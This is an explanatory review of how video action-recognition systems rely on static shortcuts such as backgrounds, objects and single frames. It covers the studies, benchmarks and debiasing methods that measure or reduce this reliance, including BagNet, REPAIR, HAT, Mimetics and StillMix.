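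Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits, with networks that had to judge whether a digit was smaller or greater than 5. With little training data, the networks relied on colour, and with more they switched to shape. In another version, the pictures also contained small watermarks that predicted the label very well but took many examples to learn. Networks used the digit's shape at intermediate amounts of data, then switched to the watermarks when given more. Across both versions, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. More data can therefore lead a network away from the intended solution as well as towards it. The theory assumes that a network uses one kind of feature at a time, but the trained networks shifted gradually.

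The same theory suggests earlier training on varied data could make complicated features easier to learn. This might help explain why *Seeing Beyond the Scene* found less reliance on the background in video language models than in other systems, though it found some in every type. *InstrAct* (2026) also cites evidence that models trained on video and text rely heavily on static cues even when they receive several frames.

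### What a bag of frames can't represent

Some systems can't detect certain events however much data they have, because their design discards the necessary information. The bag of frames is the clearest case. Let *f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₜ) be the features that an encoder computes separately from each of *t* frames, and let the system's output depend only on their average:

output = *g*( [*f*(*x*₁) + *f*(*x*₂) + … + *f*(*x*ₜ)] / *t* )

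A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so reordering the frames leaves the average, and therefore the output of *g*, unchanged. This is true for any *f* and any *g*, so using a larger encoder or replacing *g* with a powerful language model doesn't make the output depend on frame order.

Suppose the encoder outputs the angle of a door in each frame. For four frames of a door opening, it outputs 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, which average 45. Playing the clip backwards shows the door closing and reverses the order of the numbers, but the average is still 45. A system that has to choose between "opening" and "closing" from the average alone will give both clips the same answer, so it will be right about one of them and score exactly 50% on any test made of such pairs.

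Real videos of closing a door are rarely exact reversals of videos of opening one. People often pull a refrigerator open by the handle and push it shut with a flat hand, and a single frame may show which they are doing. A model that sees the frames without their order can therefore score above 50% at telling opening from closing, even though it has no information about which way the door moved.

However, averaging doesn't destroy order inside a feature. If the encoder computes the change in angle between neighbouring frames, the opening door gives +30, +30 and +30, and the closing door gives −30, −30 and −30, so the averages differ. Features computed over short clips keep local order in this way, but the average still discards the order of the clips. The proof also fails if a frame's position changes how its content counts towards the average. Adding the position to the features isn't enough,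 because the positions have the same sum in any order. But if the system multiplies each angle by the frame's position (1 to 4) before averaging, the opening door gives 150 and the closing door gives 75. Such a system has access to the order, but only a test, such as shuffling the frames, can show whether it uses it.

### From visual words to BagNet

A bag of frames is one example of a bag of features, a representation that records which parts are present and discards their arrangement. The idea comes from text analysis, where a "bag of words" records how often each word occurs in a document but not where. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes the version for images. Researchers grouped similar small image features into "visual words", counted how often each occurred and trained a classifier on the counts.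 Before deep learning, these methods were the most successful at large-scale object recognition, with up to 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs.

The same counting works for video. According to Li and Vasconcelos, early action recognition relied mainly on compact descriptions built from hand-designed features of space and time. A system that only counts these features over a whole video keeps the local movements but loses their order.

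Brendel and Bethge tested how well a modern network could do under the same restriction. Their BagNet calculates how strongly each small square patch of a picture supports each label, then averages the results with no information about where the patches were. They built versions with patches 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide, for pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. With 17-pixel patches, BagNet reached 80.5% top-5 accuracy, about as good as AlexNet, an influential early deep network. With 33-pixel patches, which each cover about 2% of the picture, it reached 87.6%.

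BagNet showed that a system can do well on ImageNet without information about how an object's parts fit together, so a high score on ImageNet isn't evidence that a network uses overall shape. Some of the image patches BagNet relied on were also shortcuts. It often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people like to be photographed holding their catch.

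The BagNet result didn't prove that other networks work the same way. VGG-16, an older network, came close: its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on pictures that kept the local textures but scrambled the overall shapes. Deeper networks responded more to combinations of distant parts. A network can also ignore how parts are arranged without relying on the background. In a picture of a deer in a forest, BagNet largely ignored the forest and used evidence from the animal.

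### When ignoring order is right

Strafforello, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Video BagNet*, applied the idea to time. They reduced the number of consecutive frames that each final feature of a three-dimensional network could draw on, known as the temporal receptive field, from 217 to 33, 17, 9 or 1. All the versions then averaged their features over the video.

Their first test used videos of a handwritten digit that made two movements in succession. The three labels stood for the three possible pairs of vertical, horizontal and diagonal movement, regardless of order. In training, each pair always came in the same order. When the researchers swapped the order in half of the test videos, the original network's accuracy was about 66%, close to the 67% expected if it classified the familiar half correctly and guessed among three labels on the rest (50 + 50/3). The nine-frame version stayed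 above 98.5%.

The length of the movements explains why the 17- and 33-frame versions sometimes failed too. If each movement lasts 16 frames, a nine-frame window can take 24 positions across the two movements, and in 16 of them it contains only one movement. A 17-frame window always contains some of both, so the network can learn their order even though the final average discards the order of the windows.

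Strafforello and colleagues also used MultiTHUMOS, a set of 400 sports videos in which a system has to list all the actions that occur. They trained every version from scratch and measured mean average precision:

| Temporal receptive field | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| 1 frame | 12.60% |
| 9 frames | 30.21% |
| 17 frames | 28.97% |
| 33 frames | 26.37% |
| Over 100 frames (original network) | 22.45% |

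Short movements improved the results, but longer stretches of video made them worse. The single-frame result probably makes movement look more useful than it is, because an older single-frame network pretrained on ImageNet scored 25.4%. The advantage of nine frames over more than a hundred may also depend on the small training set. Of the 20 basketball videos, 15 contained dribbling, running and passing, but only four contained them in that order. A network trained on so few videos can easily learn an order that doesn't hold in others.

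For this task, as for recognizing coffee-making, ignoring the order of the actions is the right solution, because the list is the same in any order. It also saves data, because five steps can come in 120 orders and a system that ignores order doesn't need examples of each. But the system still needs to track order within each step, since adding milk and pouring it away may involve the same jug and cup. Some questions are also about the order of the steps. A complete but unordered list of what the woman in the kitchen did doesn't show what she did just before she took out the milk.

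## How far can a classifier get without seeing the action?

Researchers can use an ablation test to check whether a benchmark requires a system to follow the action. They remove the action, for example by blacking out the person, keeping a single frame, or replacing the video with a list of the objects in it, and then measure a classifier's accuracy on what remains. If the classifier still labels most clips correctly, a system can do well on the benchmark without detecting the event.

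A high score without seeing the action shows that the data permit a shortcut, but not that any particular model uses it. A list of kitchen objects may be enough to guess "opening a refrigerator", while a model that receives the whole video may use the door's movement instead. A low score doesn't rule out a shortcut, because a better classifier might find a cue that this one missed.

### Removing the person

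He, Shirakabe and colleagues (2016), in *Human Action Recognition without Human*, ran an early test of this kind on UCF101, where chance accuracy is about 1%. They trained a network on ordinary clips, with one half processing single frames and the other processing optical flow, the apparent movement of each point from one frame to the next. The network labelled 84.3% of the intact clips correctly. The researchers then blacked out the area around the centre of every frame, where the person usually is, and tested the network without retraining it. Its accuracy fell to 47.4%. When they showed only the centre, its accuracy was 56.9%.

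Most of the information at the edges was static. The optical-flow half did better than the single-frame half on intact clips (80.3% against 74.9%), but worse without the centre (26.8% against 45.3%).

By the researchers' own count, the removal was only partial in 1,114 of the 3,783 test videos, so the network may have used a visible arm or leg in some of them. But that can't explain the whole result, because even if the network got all 1,114 of those right, it must also have got about a quarter of the others right to reach 47.4%.

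The black area could also have made the score too low, because the network had never processed such frames in training. Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019) dealt with this problem by masking all the people in the Kinetics videos and retraining a model on the masked clips. In their examples of parasailing and driving a tractor, the surroundings are enough to guess the action.

### Measuring representation bias

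Li, Li and Vasconcelos (2018), in *RESOUND*, turned the remaining accuracy into a measure called representation bias. Let *M* be the best accuracy that a classifier can reach on a dataset from one kind of information, such as the objects in single frames, and let *M*₀ be the chance level. Then

bias = log(*M* / *M*₀)

The bias is zero if that information predicts the action no better than guessing. To estimate the bias, Li and colleagues took three image networks, trained to recognise objects, scenes and the attributes of people. They left these networks unchanged and trained a simple classifier on their outputs to predict the action. The classifier scored 25 frames per clip separately and averaged the results, so the order of the frames had no effect. On UCF101, the scene features gave an accuracy of about 59.7%, compared with about 1.0% for guessing, so the bias was ln(59.7/1.0) = 4.09.

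The next table gives their object bias for four datasets. The last two columns follow from the formula.

| Dataset | Labels | Object bias | Highest possible bias | Accuracy from object features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTH (an early, small dataset) | 6 | 1.47 | 1.79 | about 73% |
| Diving48 | 48 | 1.48 | 3.87 | about 9% |
| UCF101 | 101 | 4.33 | 4.62 | about 76% |
| Kinetics | 400 | 4.51 | 5.99 | about 23% |

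Li and colleagues' measure of bias is useful for comparing kinds of information on one dataset, but misleading for comparing datasets with different numbers of labels. They describe Kinetics as the most biased of the eight datasets they measured, and conclude that making a dataset larger doesn't remove the bias. But a classifier using object features correctly labeled only 23% of Kinetics, compared with 76% of UCF101. Kinetics has the higher bias because a random guess among its 400 labels is much less likely to be right. For the same reason, KTH and Diving48 have almost the same bias, although object features are enough to classify most of KTH and very little of Diving48.

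It can also be too low, since nobody can try every classifier. Li and colleagues note that another network reached 85.1% on UCF101 from three colour frames, well above the 76% in the table.

They don't regard bias as a fault in itself, since a system should detect people if that helps it recognise an action. They are concerned about what researchers conclude from a benchmark, and they compare the problem to a study of exercise and heart attacks that has to control for age and wealth. They call a dataset "well calibrated" if the information the task requires gives better results than any other kind.

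The Diving48 dataset is designed to limit how well a classifier can do without seeing the action. It has 18,404 clips of competitive dives, all with a board, a pool and spectators. The labels differ in the take-off, the number of somersaults and twists, and the position in the air, so the surroundings do little to distinguish them. One three-dimensional network's accuracy rose from 11.5% with eight input frames to 27.6% with 64, which suggests that longer stretches of movement helped.

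Even here, a shortcut is possible. Li and colleagues divided each competition's clips between the training and test sets to avoid favouring particular competitions. *Recur, Attend or Convolve?* (2021) objects that this increases the risk of bias, because the benchmark never tests whether a system can recognise a dive at a site it hasn't seen.

### Reweighting the clips

Li and Vasconcelos corrected the problem with the number of labels in REPAIR, the 2019 study with the coloured digits. They defined bias as the share of the uncertainty about the label that a feature removes:

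bias = 1 − (uncertainty with the feature) / (uncertainty without it)

The bias runs from 0 to 1 for any number of labels. In the swimming example, the pool reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.29 bits, so the bias is 0.71.

REPAIR lowers this number by giving each clip a weight between 0 and 1. It alternates between training a classifier to predict the action from single frames of the weighted clips and raising the weights of the clips the classifier gets wrong. Billiards clips with a visible pool table ended up with low weights, while clips of people pushing each other tended to get high ones.

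Li and Vasconcelos then kept the 75%, 50% or 25% of clips with the highest weights, and trained and tested three video models on each subset. They compared the results with those on random subsets of the same size. Of the three models, C2D treats a video as a bag of frames, TSN (in this version) uses the differences between neighbouring frames, and I3D is a three-dimensional network. The table gives the average loss of accuracy on the REPAIR subsets. HMDB51 is a smaller dataset, mostly of film clips.

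| Dataset | C2D | TSN | I3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 21.3 points | 11.5 points | 6.5 points |
| HMDB51 | 23.6 points | 14.8 points | 15.5 points |
| Kinetics | 14.6 points | 14.6 points | 12.8 points |

C2D beat TSN on the full UCF101 dataset but lost to it on the 50% and 25% subsets. As with the pool reader, the model that depended more on static cues scored higher on the original benchmark.

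The comparison is somewhat biased against C2D. The classifier that set the weights used features from ResNet-50, an image network trained on ImageNet, and C2D is the same kind of network with the same initial training. REPAIR therefore selected clips that C2D was especially likely to misclassify. This bias less easily explains why the other two models also became less accurate, and on Kinetics the accuracy of all three fell by similar amounts.

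If the models had learned to rely less on static cues, they should also do better on videos from another dataset. Li and Vasconcelos trained I3D on 12 Kinetics actions and tested it on the same actions in HMDB51. Mean average precision rose from 61.5% with all the training clips to between 63.1% and 63.5% with the REPAIR subsets. The gain was small, but it appeared even with only a quarter of the clips.

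### Replacing the video with words

It is hard to separate objects from scenes with image features. For each dataset that Li and colleagues measured, the biases for objects, scenes and people were similar, perhaps because a network trained to name objects also responds to their surroundings. Shvetsova, Nagrani and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiasing through Textual Descriptions*, gained more control over what remains by turning the videos into text:

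1. They took eight evenly spaced frames from each video and had a vision-language model describe each one.
2. A language model reduced the descriptions to a list of objects, a list of activities (actions together with their objects) or a list of verbs without objects.
3. A text-embedding model turned these lists into numbers, so that texts with related meanings had similar numbers.
4. A classifier used the numbers to predict the label of the video.

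They did the last step in two ways, to separate two reasons why objects might give away the label. First, they chose the label whose numbers were closest to those of the list, with no training on the dataset. This measures what they call common-sense bias, such as guessing "playing piano" from the word "piano". Second, they trained a simple classifier on the dataset's own training clips, which also lets it learn associations peculiar to that dataset, which they call dataset bias. For example, a flower bouquet often appears in clips labelled "apply makeup".

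The table shows accuracy on six benchmarks. Kinetics-600 and Kinetics-700 are larger versions of Kinetics-400, and Moments in Time is another large collection of labelled videos.

| Benchmark | Activities, untrained | Verbs, untrained | Objects, untrained | Objects, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 67.4% | 50.8% | 63.3% | 80.3% |
| Kinetics-400 | 45.2% | 24.8% | 45.9% | 60.7% |
| Kinetics-600 | 41.4% | 21.4% | 41.8% | 60.4% |
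| Kinetics-700 | 36.7% | 17.6% | 37.0% | 52.3% |
| Moments in Time | 21.0% | 16.2% | 21.0% | 27.8% |
| Something-Something V2 | 6.4% | 5.8% | 5.3% | 13.6% |

A classifier given only a list of the objects in each video correctly labels four-fifths of UCF101 and more than half of Kinetics-400. Adding information about what people are doing improves accuracy very little. On Something-Something V2, where workers chose their own objects, accuracy from the list alone drops to 13.6%, which is still more than 20 times chance.

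The labels partly explain the low scores for verbs. "Playing piano" and "playing violin" have the same verb, so only the object can distinguish them. The piano is also part of the event, like the pitcher's baseball. It can still be a shortcut, because someone can stand next to a piano without playing it.

Training on the dataset raised the object-based score by 17 points on UCF101 and by about 15 on Kinetics-400. Shvetsova and colleagues take this as a sign that labels correlate with objects not directly related to them. That is plausible, but some of the gain may be harmless, since training also teaches the classifier how the dataset uses its labels.

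The descriptions were fairly accurate. Seven people checked 761 objects described in 100 frames from UCF101 and confirmed 87.6% of them. The researchers reviewed the other 94 and classed 45 as hallucinations, or 6% of all the objects checked.

They also measured accuracy from a single frame, using the full descriptions without training. The middle frame gave 61.3% on UCF101, compared with 66.3% for all eight frames in order. On Kinetics-400, the figures were 39.7% and 48.0%. Averaging the eight frames, which discards their order, gave 66.7% on UCF101 and 46.6% on Kinetics-400, so order made little difference. But this is weak evidence about movement, because descriptions of still frames leave most of it out. The method may therefore miss shortcuts in characteristic movements, such as the way a camera follows a runner.

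### What happens without the easy clips

Shvetsova and colleagues then removed the clips that all nine of their classifiers labelled correctly from the objects. The classifiers differed in their training samples or in the wording of the instructions to the text-embedding model. The removed clips made up 73% of the UCF101 test clips, 55% of Kinetics-400 and 7% of Something-Something V2.

They tested 24 video models on the original and the reduced test sets. They kept each model fixed and trained only a small final part on the full training set. Most models did notably worse on the reduced sets, except on Something-Something V2. The results for two of the models show how much a comparison can change:

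| Test set | Higher-scoring model | Lower-scoring model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101, all clips | 99.0% | 81.4% | 17.6 points |
| UCF101, reduced | 98.1% | 57.7% | 40.4 points |
| Kinetics-400, all clips | 85.0% | 61.4% | 23.6 points |
| Kinetics-400, reduced | 71.9% | 36.9% | 35.0 points |

Some model rankings also reversed. On UCF101, for example, a version of VideoMAE and a version of VideoMamba changed places. In general, the VideoMAE models lost the least and the All-in-one models lost the most. Larger models, and to some extent those with more training data, also tended to lose less.

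Shvetsova and colleagues conclude that current models rely strongly on objects. The losses are consistent with that but don't prove it, because clips with clearly visible objects may also be easier in other ways. Even a system that ignores objects could lose accuracy when these clips are removed. Suppose it is right on 95% of clear clips and 60% of unclear ones. If 80% of the removed clips are clear but only 40% of the others are, its accuracy will be 88% on the removed clips and 74% on the rest. With the proportions of removed and remaining clips in Kinetics-400, its score would fall from about 82% to 74%.

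The mix of labels changes as well. "Apply eye makeup" became much rarer in the reduced UCF101 because its clips are so often identifiable from their objects. The researchers therefore made balanced versions that remove the same number of clips but keep the original proportions of labels. On the balanced UCF101, the lower-scoring model in the table lost 13.1 points instead of 23.7. Part of the original loss may have come from the harder mix of labels. But balancing also puts back some clips that are identifiable from their objects, so the smaller loss isn't a pure measure of reliance on objects either.

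### Recognising a recipe from one step

A shortcut can also be a smaller event. The label "making pancakes" covers several minutes of work, but a system can assign it just by recognising someone frying a pancake. In *Are current long-term video understanding datasets long-term?*, Strafforello, Schutte and van Gemert (2023) call an action long-term if it has a single label and a viewer can recognise it only from several short actions together. One of their examples is shoplifting, which requires putting a product in a pocket and then leaving without paying.

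In Breakfast, a collection of videos of people preparing ten kinds of breakfast, 70.8% of the annotated short actions occur in only one recipe. In CrossTask, a set of instructional videos, the figure is 89.5%.

To find out whether this matters in practice, the researchers asked 167 online participants to choose the right label from a list. Some watched whole videos and others watched a single segment, and each video or segment received about 12 votes. From each video's segments, they took the one on which voters agreed most and used its most popular label as the answer for the whole video.

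| Dataset and task | Videos | Correct from the whole video | Correct from one segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast, recipe | 30 | 28 | 27 |
| CrossTask, task | 36 | 36 | 35 |
| LVU, place | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| LVU, relationship between characters | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| LVU, way of speaking | 10 | 8 | 6 |

LVU consists of two- to three-minute film clips. Some of its labels apply to only some of the characters, which caused errors in both groups. The LVU figures are only a rough guide because there were so few videos, but the results for Breakfast and CrossTask make it hard to argue that these datasets require long-term information.

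But across all the Breakfast segments, only 54% of individual votes were correct, compared with 87% for whole videos. Participants were least certain about the early segments, probably because the finished dish appears near the end. A system that looks at a few short segments might therefore still need to find an informative one.

The study tested people, so it shows what can be recognised from the videos but not how networks use them. Recognising a pancake from the frying is a shortcut only if the claim is that a model can follow a long process.

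### Is a filtered test unnatural?

One objection to removing the easy clips is that the remaining test no longer resembles the world. Pianos tend to appear with piano playing, and a system that uses this correlation will usually be right. The higher-scoring model in the earlier table was 85.0% accurate on Kinetics-400 and 71.9% on the reduced set, which implies about 96% on the removed clips. For someone whose videos resemble Kinetics, 85.0% is a better forecast than 71.9%, which would be much too low.

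The objection holds for everyday accuracy, but a claim about detection needs a different test. In *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2020) distinguish tests that keep the usual link between a cue and a label from tests that change it, for example by showing frogs against the sky and birds in swamps. Pictures that keep the link can't show what a system relies on, as with the stars and moons, so removing them loses little information about detection.

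Filtering out too many clips, however, can reverse the shortcut. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 swimming clips, of which 950 show a pool, and 1,000 other clips, of which 50 do. If a tester deletes every clip that can be labeled correctly by checking for a pool, the remaining clips are 50 of swimming without a pool and 50 of something else with one. A system could then score 100% by answering "swimming" whenever there is no pool. If the tester instead keeps 50 clips of each combination (swimming or not, with or without a pool), the presence of a pool doesn't predict the label, and the system has to use something else.

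REPAIR aims for the second result. Its classifier keeps learning as the weights change, so it would learn a reversed cue, and the weights would shift again. Shvetsova and colleagues removed clips only once, but they cautiously removed a clip only if all nine classifiers got it right. Their figures imply that objects alone would still give roughly 13% accuracy on the reduced Kinetics-400. Objects are still much less useful there than in ordinary videos, so the reduced set will underrate a system that sensibly relies on them when the action is hard to see.

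A tester can report both scores, one as a forecast of performance on similar videos and the other as evidence about detection. Filtering also requires clips that show the cue without the action or the action without the cue. In the swimming example, only 100 of the 2,000 clips do. If every swimming clip had a pool and no other clip did, filtering would leave no clips, and someone would have to film or edit new ones.

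## Does the system follow the action or its surroundings when the two disagree?

Removing part of a video shows what a classifier can do with the rest, but not what it relies on when it sees the whole video. In *Mimetics*, Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019) tested a network that labelled 74.5% of ordinary Kinetics clips correctly. The network could use either the people or their surroundings. It still got 38.7% right when they greyed out the people, and 45.7% when they greyed out everything except boxes around the people, although the boxes also contained some scenery and objects.

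In a cue-conflict test, the action matches one label and the setting or appearance matches another. Suppose a network adds up points for each label, and a swimmer's movement adds 2 points to "swimming" while a pool adds 3. The network labels an ordinary clip correctly, and still does if a tester removes either the swimmer or the pool. If the tester instead puts the swimmer on a golf course, which adds 3 points to "playing golf", the network answers "playing golf". If the movement added 4 points, the removal tests would give the same results, but the network would answer "swimming" for the golf course clip.

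The predicted label shows only which cue is stronger. A network that predicts "playing golf" may still have detected the swimming.

### Putting a person in the wrong scene

Chung, Wu and Russakovsky, in *Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation* (2022), built the Human-centric Analysis Toolkit (HAT) to make such videos automatically:

1. A segmentation program outlines the person in every frame.
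2. A second program removes the person and fills in the gap, which leaves a clip of the background only.
3. The toolkit pastes the person from one clip onto the background of a clip from another class.

They used only clips in which the person takes up 5% to 50% of each frame, or 5,631 of the 19,877 Kinetics-400 validation clips, and pasted each person into three different scenes. Two numbers summarise a model's answers:

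- Swap Human Accuracy (SHAcc) is the percentage of swapped clips that the model labels with the person's action.
- Swap Background Error (SBErr) is the percentage that it labels with the action from the background clip.

Across 74 models trained on Kinetics-400, an average of 16.8% of answers matched the action being performed (SHAcc) and 29.5% matched the action associated with the background (SBErr). The other 53.7% matched neither. Both averages are far above the 0.25% expected from guessing, so the models were using both cues. When they chose one of the two actions, they chose the background's 64% of the time.

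The toolkit can also control how different the new scene is. The table shows two of the better models, SlowFast and CSN. Both are three-dimensional networks, and this version of CSN had extra training on 65 million social-media videos.

| New scene | SlowFast SHAcc | SlowFast SBErr | CSN SHAcc | CSN SBErr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the same class | 69.6% | n/a | 72.9% | n/a |
| From a class with similar scenes | 29.2% | 29.4% | 35.6% | 28.4% |
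| From a random other class | 18.2% | 33.6% | 25.2% | 32.2% |
| From a class with very different scenes | 15.4% | 40.0% | 22.1% | 38.0% |

A similar scene conflicts less with the person's real action, because it may also fit that action. With random scenes, all the models predicted the background's action more often than the person's.

A tester needs both SHAcc and SBErr, because two models can score about the same on one and differ on the other. With random scenes, a model called TIN had an SHAcc of 18.3%, almost the same as SlowFast, but its SBErr was only 20.8%. TIN was no better at recognising the person's action, but it made fewer errors based on the scene.

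HAT treats anything a person holds as background, so SBErr measures the influence of held objects as well as scenery. When HAT pastes someone drinking coffee into a new scene, it leaves out the mug, while the scene may still contain another person's guitar. This can raise SBErr and lower SHAcc, since the pasted person may lack an object that the action requires.

### Real people miming

Miming can separate an action from its usual context without any video editing. Weinzaepfel and Rogez's Mimetics dataset has 713 clips of people miming 50 of the Kinetics actions. The usual objects and scene may be absent, or the context may be misleading. In one clip, soccer players pretend to bowl with a soccer ball, and a network classifies the action as "shooting goal". In another, someone pretends to play the piano on a cloth-covered table, and the network classifies it as "massaging back".

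Weinzaepfel and Rogez trained three networks on Kinetics and tested them on the mimes. One received colour frames, one received optical flow, and one received features from a program that estimates body poses.

| Mimetics clips | Number | Colour | Optical flow | Body pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 713 | 8.4% | 11.5% | 14.3% |
| No relevant object or scene | 584 | 4.5% | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| Actions with a small object or none | 268 | 11.2% | 12.3% | 9.0% |
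| Actions with a large object | 445 | 6.7% | 11.0% | 17.5% |

The pose network did best on actions that normally involve a large object, such as a guitar. The colour network did better on actions with a small object or none. In videos of people brushing their teeth, for example, the hand mostly hides the toothbrush, so the colour network learned to use the hands and face.

The scores may be low partly because many of the 400 labels are hard to tell apart in a mime. When Weinzaepfel and Rogez trained the pose network on only the 50 mimed actions, its accuracy, averaged over actions, rose from 14.2% to 25.1%. Mimetics also doesn't separate errors caused by misleading scenery from errors caused by unfamiliar movement.

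In *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?*, Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025) separated the action from its surroundings by keeping the movement fixed and changing the background. They animated a human figure using motion capture recordings of two actors. Their benchmark, MIME, has 86 mimed performances, each shown against a blank, a matching and a misleading background. For a mimed basketball shot, the matching background is a basketball court and the misleading one might be a living room. The table gives accuracy on four-option multiple-choice questions.

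| | Blank | Matching | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.3% | 68.6% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.9% | 66.3% | 37.2% |
| Phi 3.5 | 29.1% | 73.3% | 31.4% |
| People | 99.6% | 98.5% | 99.2% |

The background hardly affected people but changed the models' scores by about 30 to 40 points. The wrong answer options were chosen at random, so they may not have included an action that fitted the misleading background. Without answer options, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 19.8%, 51.2% and 12.8% on the three backgrounds.

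The models did poorly partly because the task was unfamiliar. After three worked examples, GPT-4o mini's multiple-choice score on blank backgrounds rose to 74.4%, which supports Firestone's warning about mistaking poor performance for a missing ability. But the gap between its scores with matching and misleading backgrounds also widened, from 29 points to 42 (94.2% versus 52.3%). These models are older and mostly small, so their scores are a poor guide to the strongest systems of 2026.

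### Encoders and video language models

In December 2025, *Seeing Beyond the Scene* used HAT's swapped clips to compare two image-text encoders (CLIP and SigLIP2), a conventional video classifier (Slow-Only) and a family of video language models (InternVL3). The image-text encoders received only the middle frame of each clip.

The researchers tested the first three systems with all 400 Kinetics labels. They also had every system choose among five labels: the person's action, the action that matches the background and three random ones. The final column shows accuracy on Mimetics.

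| System | Labels | SHAcc | SBErr | Mimetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | 400 | 11.7% | 26.2% | 6.3% |
| CLIP | 400 | 4.3% | 15.1% | 5.8% |
| SigLIP2 | 400 | 4.1% | 20.0% | 4.6% |
| Slow-Only | 5 | 35.8% | 55.4% | 57.6% |
| CLIP | 5 | 29.3% | 53.7% | 46.8% |
| SigLIP2 | 5 | 25.5% | 58.9% | 49.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 5 | 40.3% | 48.8% | 62.8% |
| InternVL3-78B | 5 | 45.7% | 48.4% | 66.6% |

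The scores with 400 labels aren't comparable to the scores with five, because the shorter list has fewer labels that match neither the person's action nor the background. With five labels, even the larger language model chose the action that matched the background slightly more often than the one the person was performing.

The averages combine scenes with very different results. CLIP classified 89.1% of the clips with a weather-forecast background as "presenting weather forecast", but never classified a clip as "dancing ballet" because of a ballet background.

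Larger versions of InternVL3 had higher SHAcc but about the same SBErr. Giving the model more frames improved both. This suggests that some errors came from limited input, though extra frames show more of the person's postures as well as more movement.

The researchers also changed the instructions to GPT-4o mini. With a neutral question, its SHAcc was 39.1% and its SBErr was 51.4%. Telling it to consider only the person and their motion raised SHAcc to 40.9% and lowered SBErr to 47.0%. GPT-4.1 then wrote 20 more prompts, using the scores of earlier ones as feedback. The best of these produced an SHAcc of 46.7% and an SBErr of 41.6%.

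It's not clear that this prompt made the model attend to movement. Nearly all 20 prompts gave the same instruction in slightly different words, yet SHAcc ranged from 39.2% to 46.7%. Even with the best prompt, the model followed the background in about two-fifths of the clips.

For classifiers, the researchers changed the input or the training data. They trained versions of Slow-Only from scratch on 50 Kinetics actions:

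| Version | Ordinary clips | SHAcc | SBErr | Mimetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.9% | 9.6% | 23.4% | 6.9% |
| Receives only the cut-out person | 23.5% | 23.3% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Learns how to weight person and background | 52.0% | 12.8% | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| Original, with swapped backgrounds added in training | 46.6% | 14.7% | 14.4% | 10.2% |

The version that received only the cut-out person had a very low SBErr because it received almost no background, but it also lost more than half its accuracy on ordinary clips. Learning how to weight the two parts avoided that loss but reduced SBErr by only 3.8 points. Adding swapped backgrounds to the training clips worked better, but it also made those clips resemble the test clips. The rise in accuracy on Mimetics, from 6.9% to 10.2%, is better evidence because the Mimetics clips are unedited.

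### The person can be a shortcut too

Replacing the background leaves static cues in the person's clothes and equipment. A swimsuit suggests swimming and a bicycle helmet suggests cycling, even if the person is standing still. *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced two sets of test videos to measure reliance on such cues.

SCUBA keeps the moving person and replaces the background with a photograph, a computer-generated artistic picture or coloured stripes. A high score means the network doesn't need the original background. SCUFO takes one frame from a SCUBA video and repeats it, so the person no longer moves. A high score on SCUFO means the network can name the action from appearance alone.

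Li and colleagues combined the results into contrasted accuracy, the percentage of video pairs for which a network labels the SCUBA video correctly and the matching SCUFO video incorrectly. They trained Swin-T, a small video transformer, on Kinetics-400. The network scored 41.7% on SCUBA, but its contrasted accuracy was 25.9%. The other 15.8 points came from videos it could also label from a single frame.

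SCUFO is a harsh test because a frozen picture may still show a posture that identifies the action, so a network that recognises cycling from the picture isn't necessarily relying on a helmet. The network also has no label for "no action", so it can pass only by naming the wrong action.

Li and colleagues therefore made a third test, in which each video shows two people associated with different actions. They put a moving person on a striped background and pasted in a motionless person from another clip, so that someone driving a golf ball might appear next to a frozen tennis player. The correct label is the moving person's action.

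They also developed StillMix, a training method meant to make any static cue unreliable:

1. Train an image network to predict the action from single frames.
2. Collect frames for which its predictions are most confident, because these probably contain strong static cues.
3. Blend a random frame from this collection into every frame of some training videos, but keep each video's original label.

If *x* is a frame of the video, *z* is the chosen still frame and λ is a random number between 0 and 1, the new frame is

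λ*x* + (1 − λ)*z*

StillMix changes the training clips instead of reweighting them as REPAIR does. A swimming video might contain a faint image of a tennis court but still have the label "swimming". A network that relies on the court will get the label wrong, so training pushes it to rely on the movement.

### When the shortcut moves

Li and colleagues compared StillMix with ActorCutMix and FAME, two methods that put the moving foreground of training videos on new backgrounds. The table shows results for Swin-T on Kinetics-400. The final test, ARAS, uses real videos of Kinetics actions in rare scenes.

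| Training | Ordinary clips | SCUBA | SCUFO (lower is better) | Moving and frozen person | ARAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.0% | 41.7% | 18.2% | 25.3% | 60.2% |
| ActorCutMix | 74.0% | 45.7% | 19.4% | 29.0% | 61.2% |
| FAME | 73.8% | 48.8% | 21.3% | 29.5% | 60.4% |
| StillMix | 73.9% | 44.1% | 5.5% | 30.8% | 62.5% |

The four versions perform almost identically on ordinary clips. On SCUBA alone, FAME is the best of the three methods and StillMix is the weakest. The ranking changes when a motionless person suggests another answer.

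The difference is clearer when the network's predictions are limited to the two people's actions. Li, Liu and colleagues report in their *Supplementary Material* that the network trained with StillMix then predicted the moving person's action 85.5% of the time, compared with 74.0% for ActorCutMix, 73.8% for FAME and 72.8% for standard training. On HMDB51, StillMix reached 92.5% and standard training 85.0%, while the two background methods did worse, with 81.6% for FAME and 81.1% for ActorCutMix.

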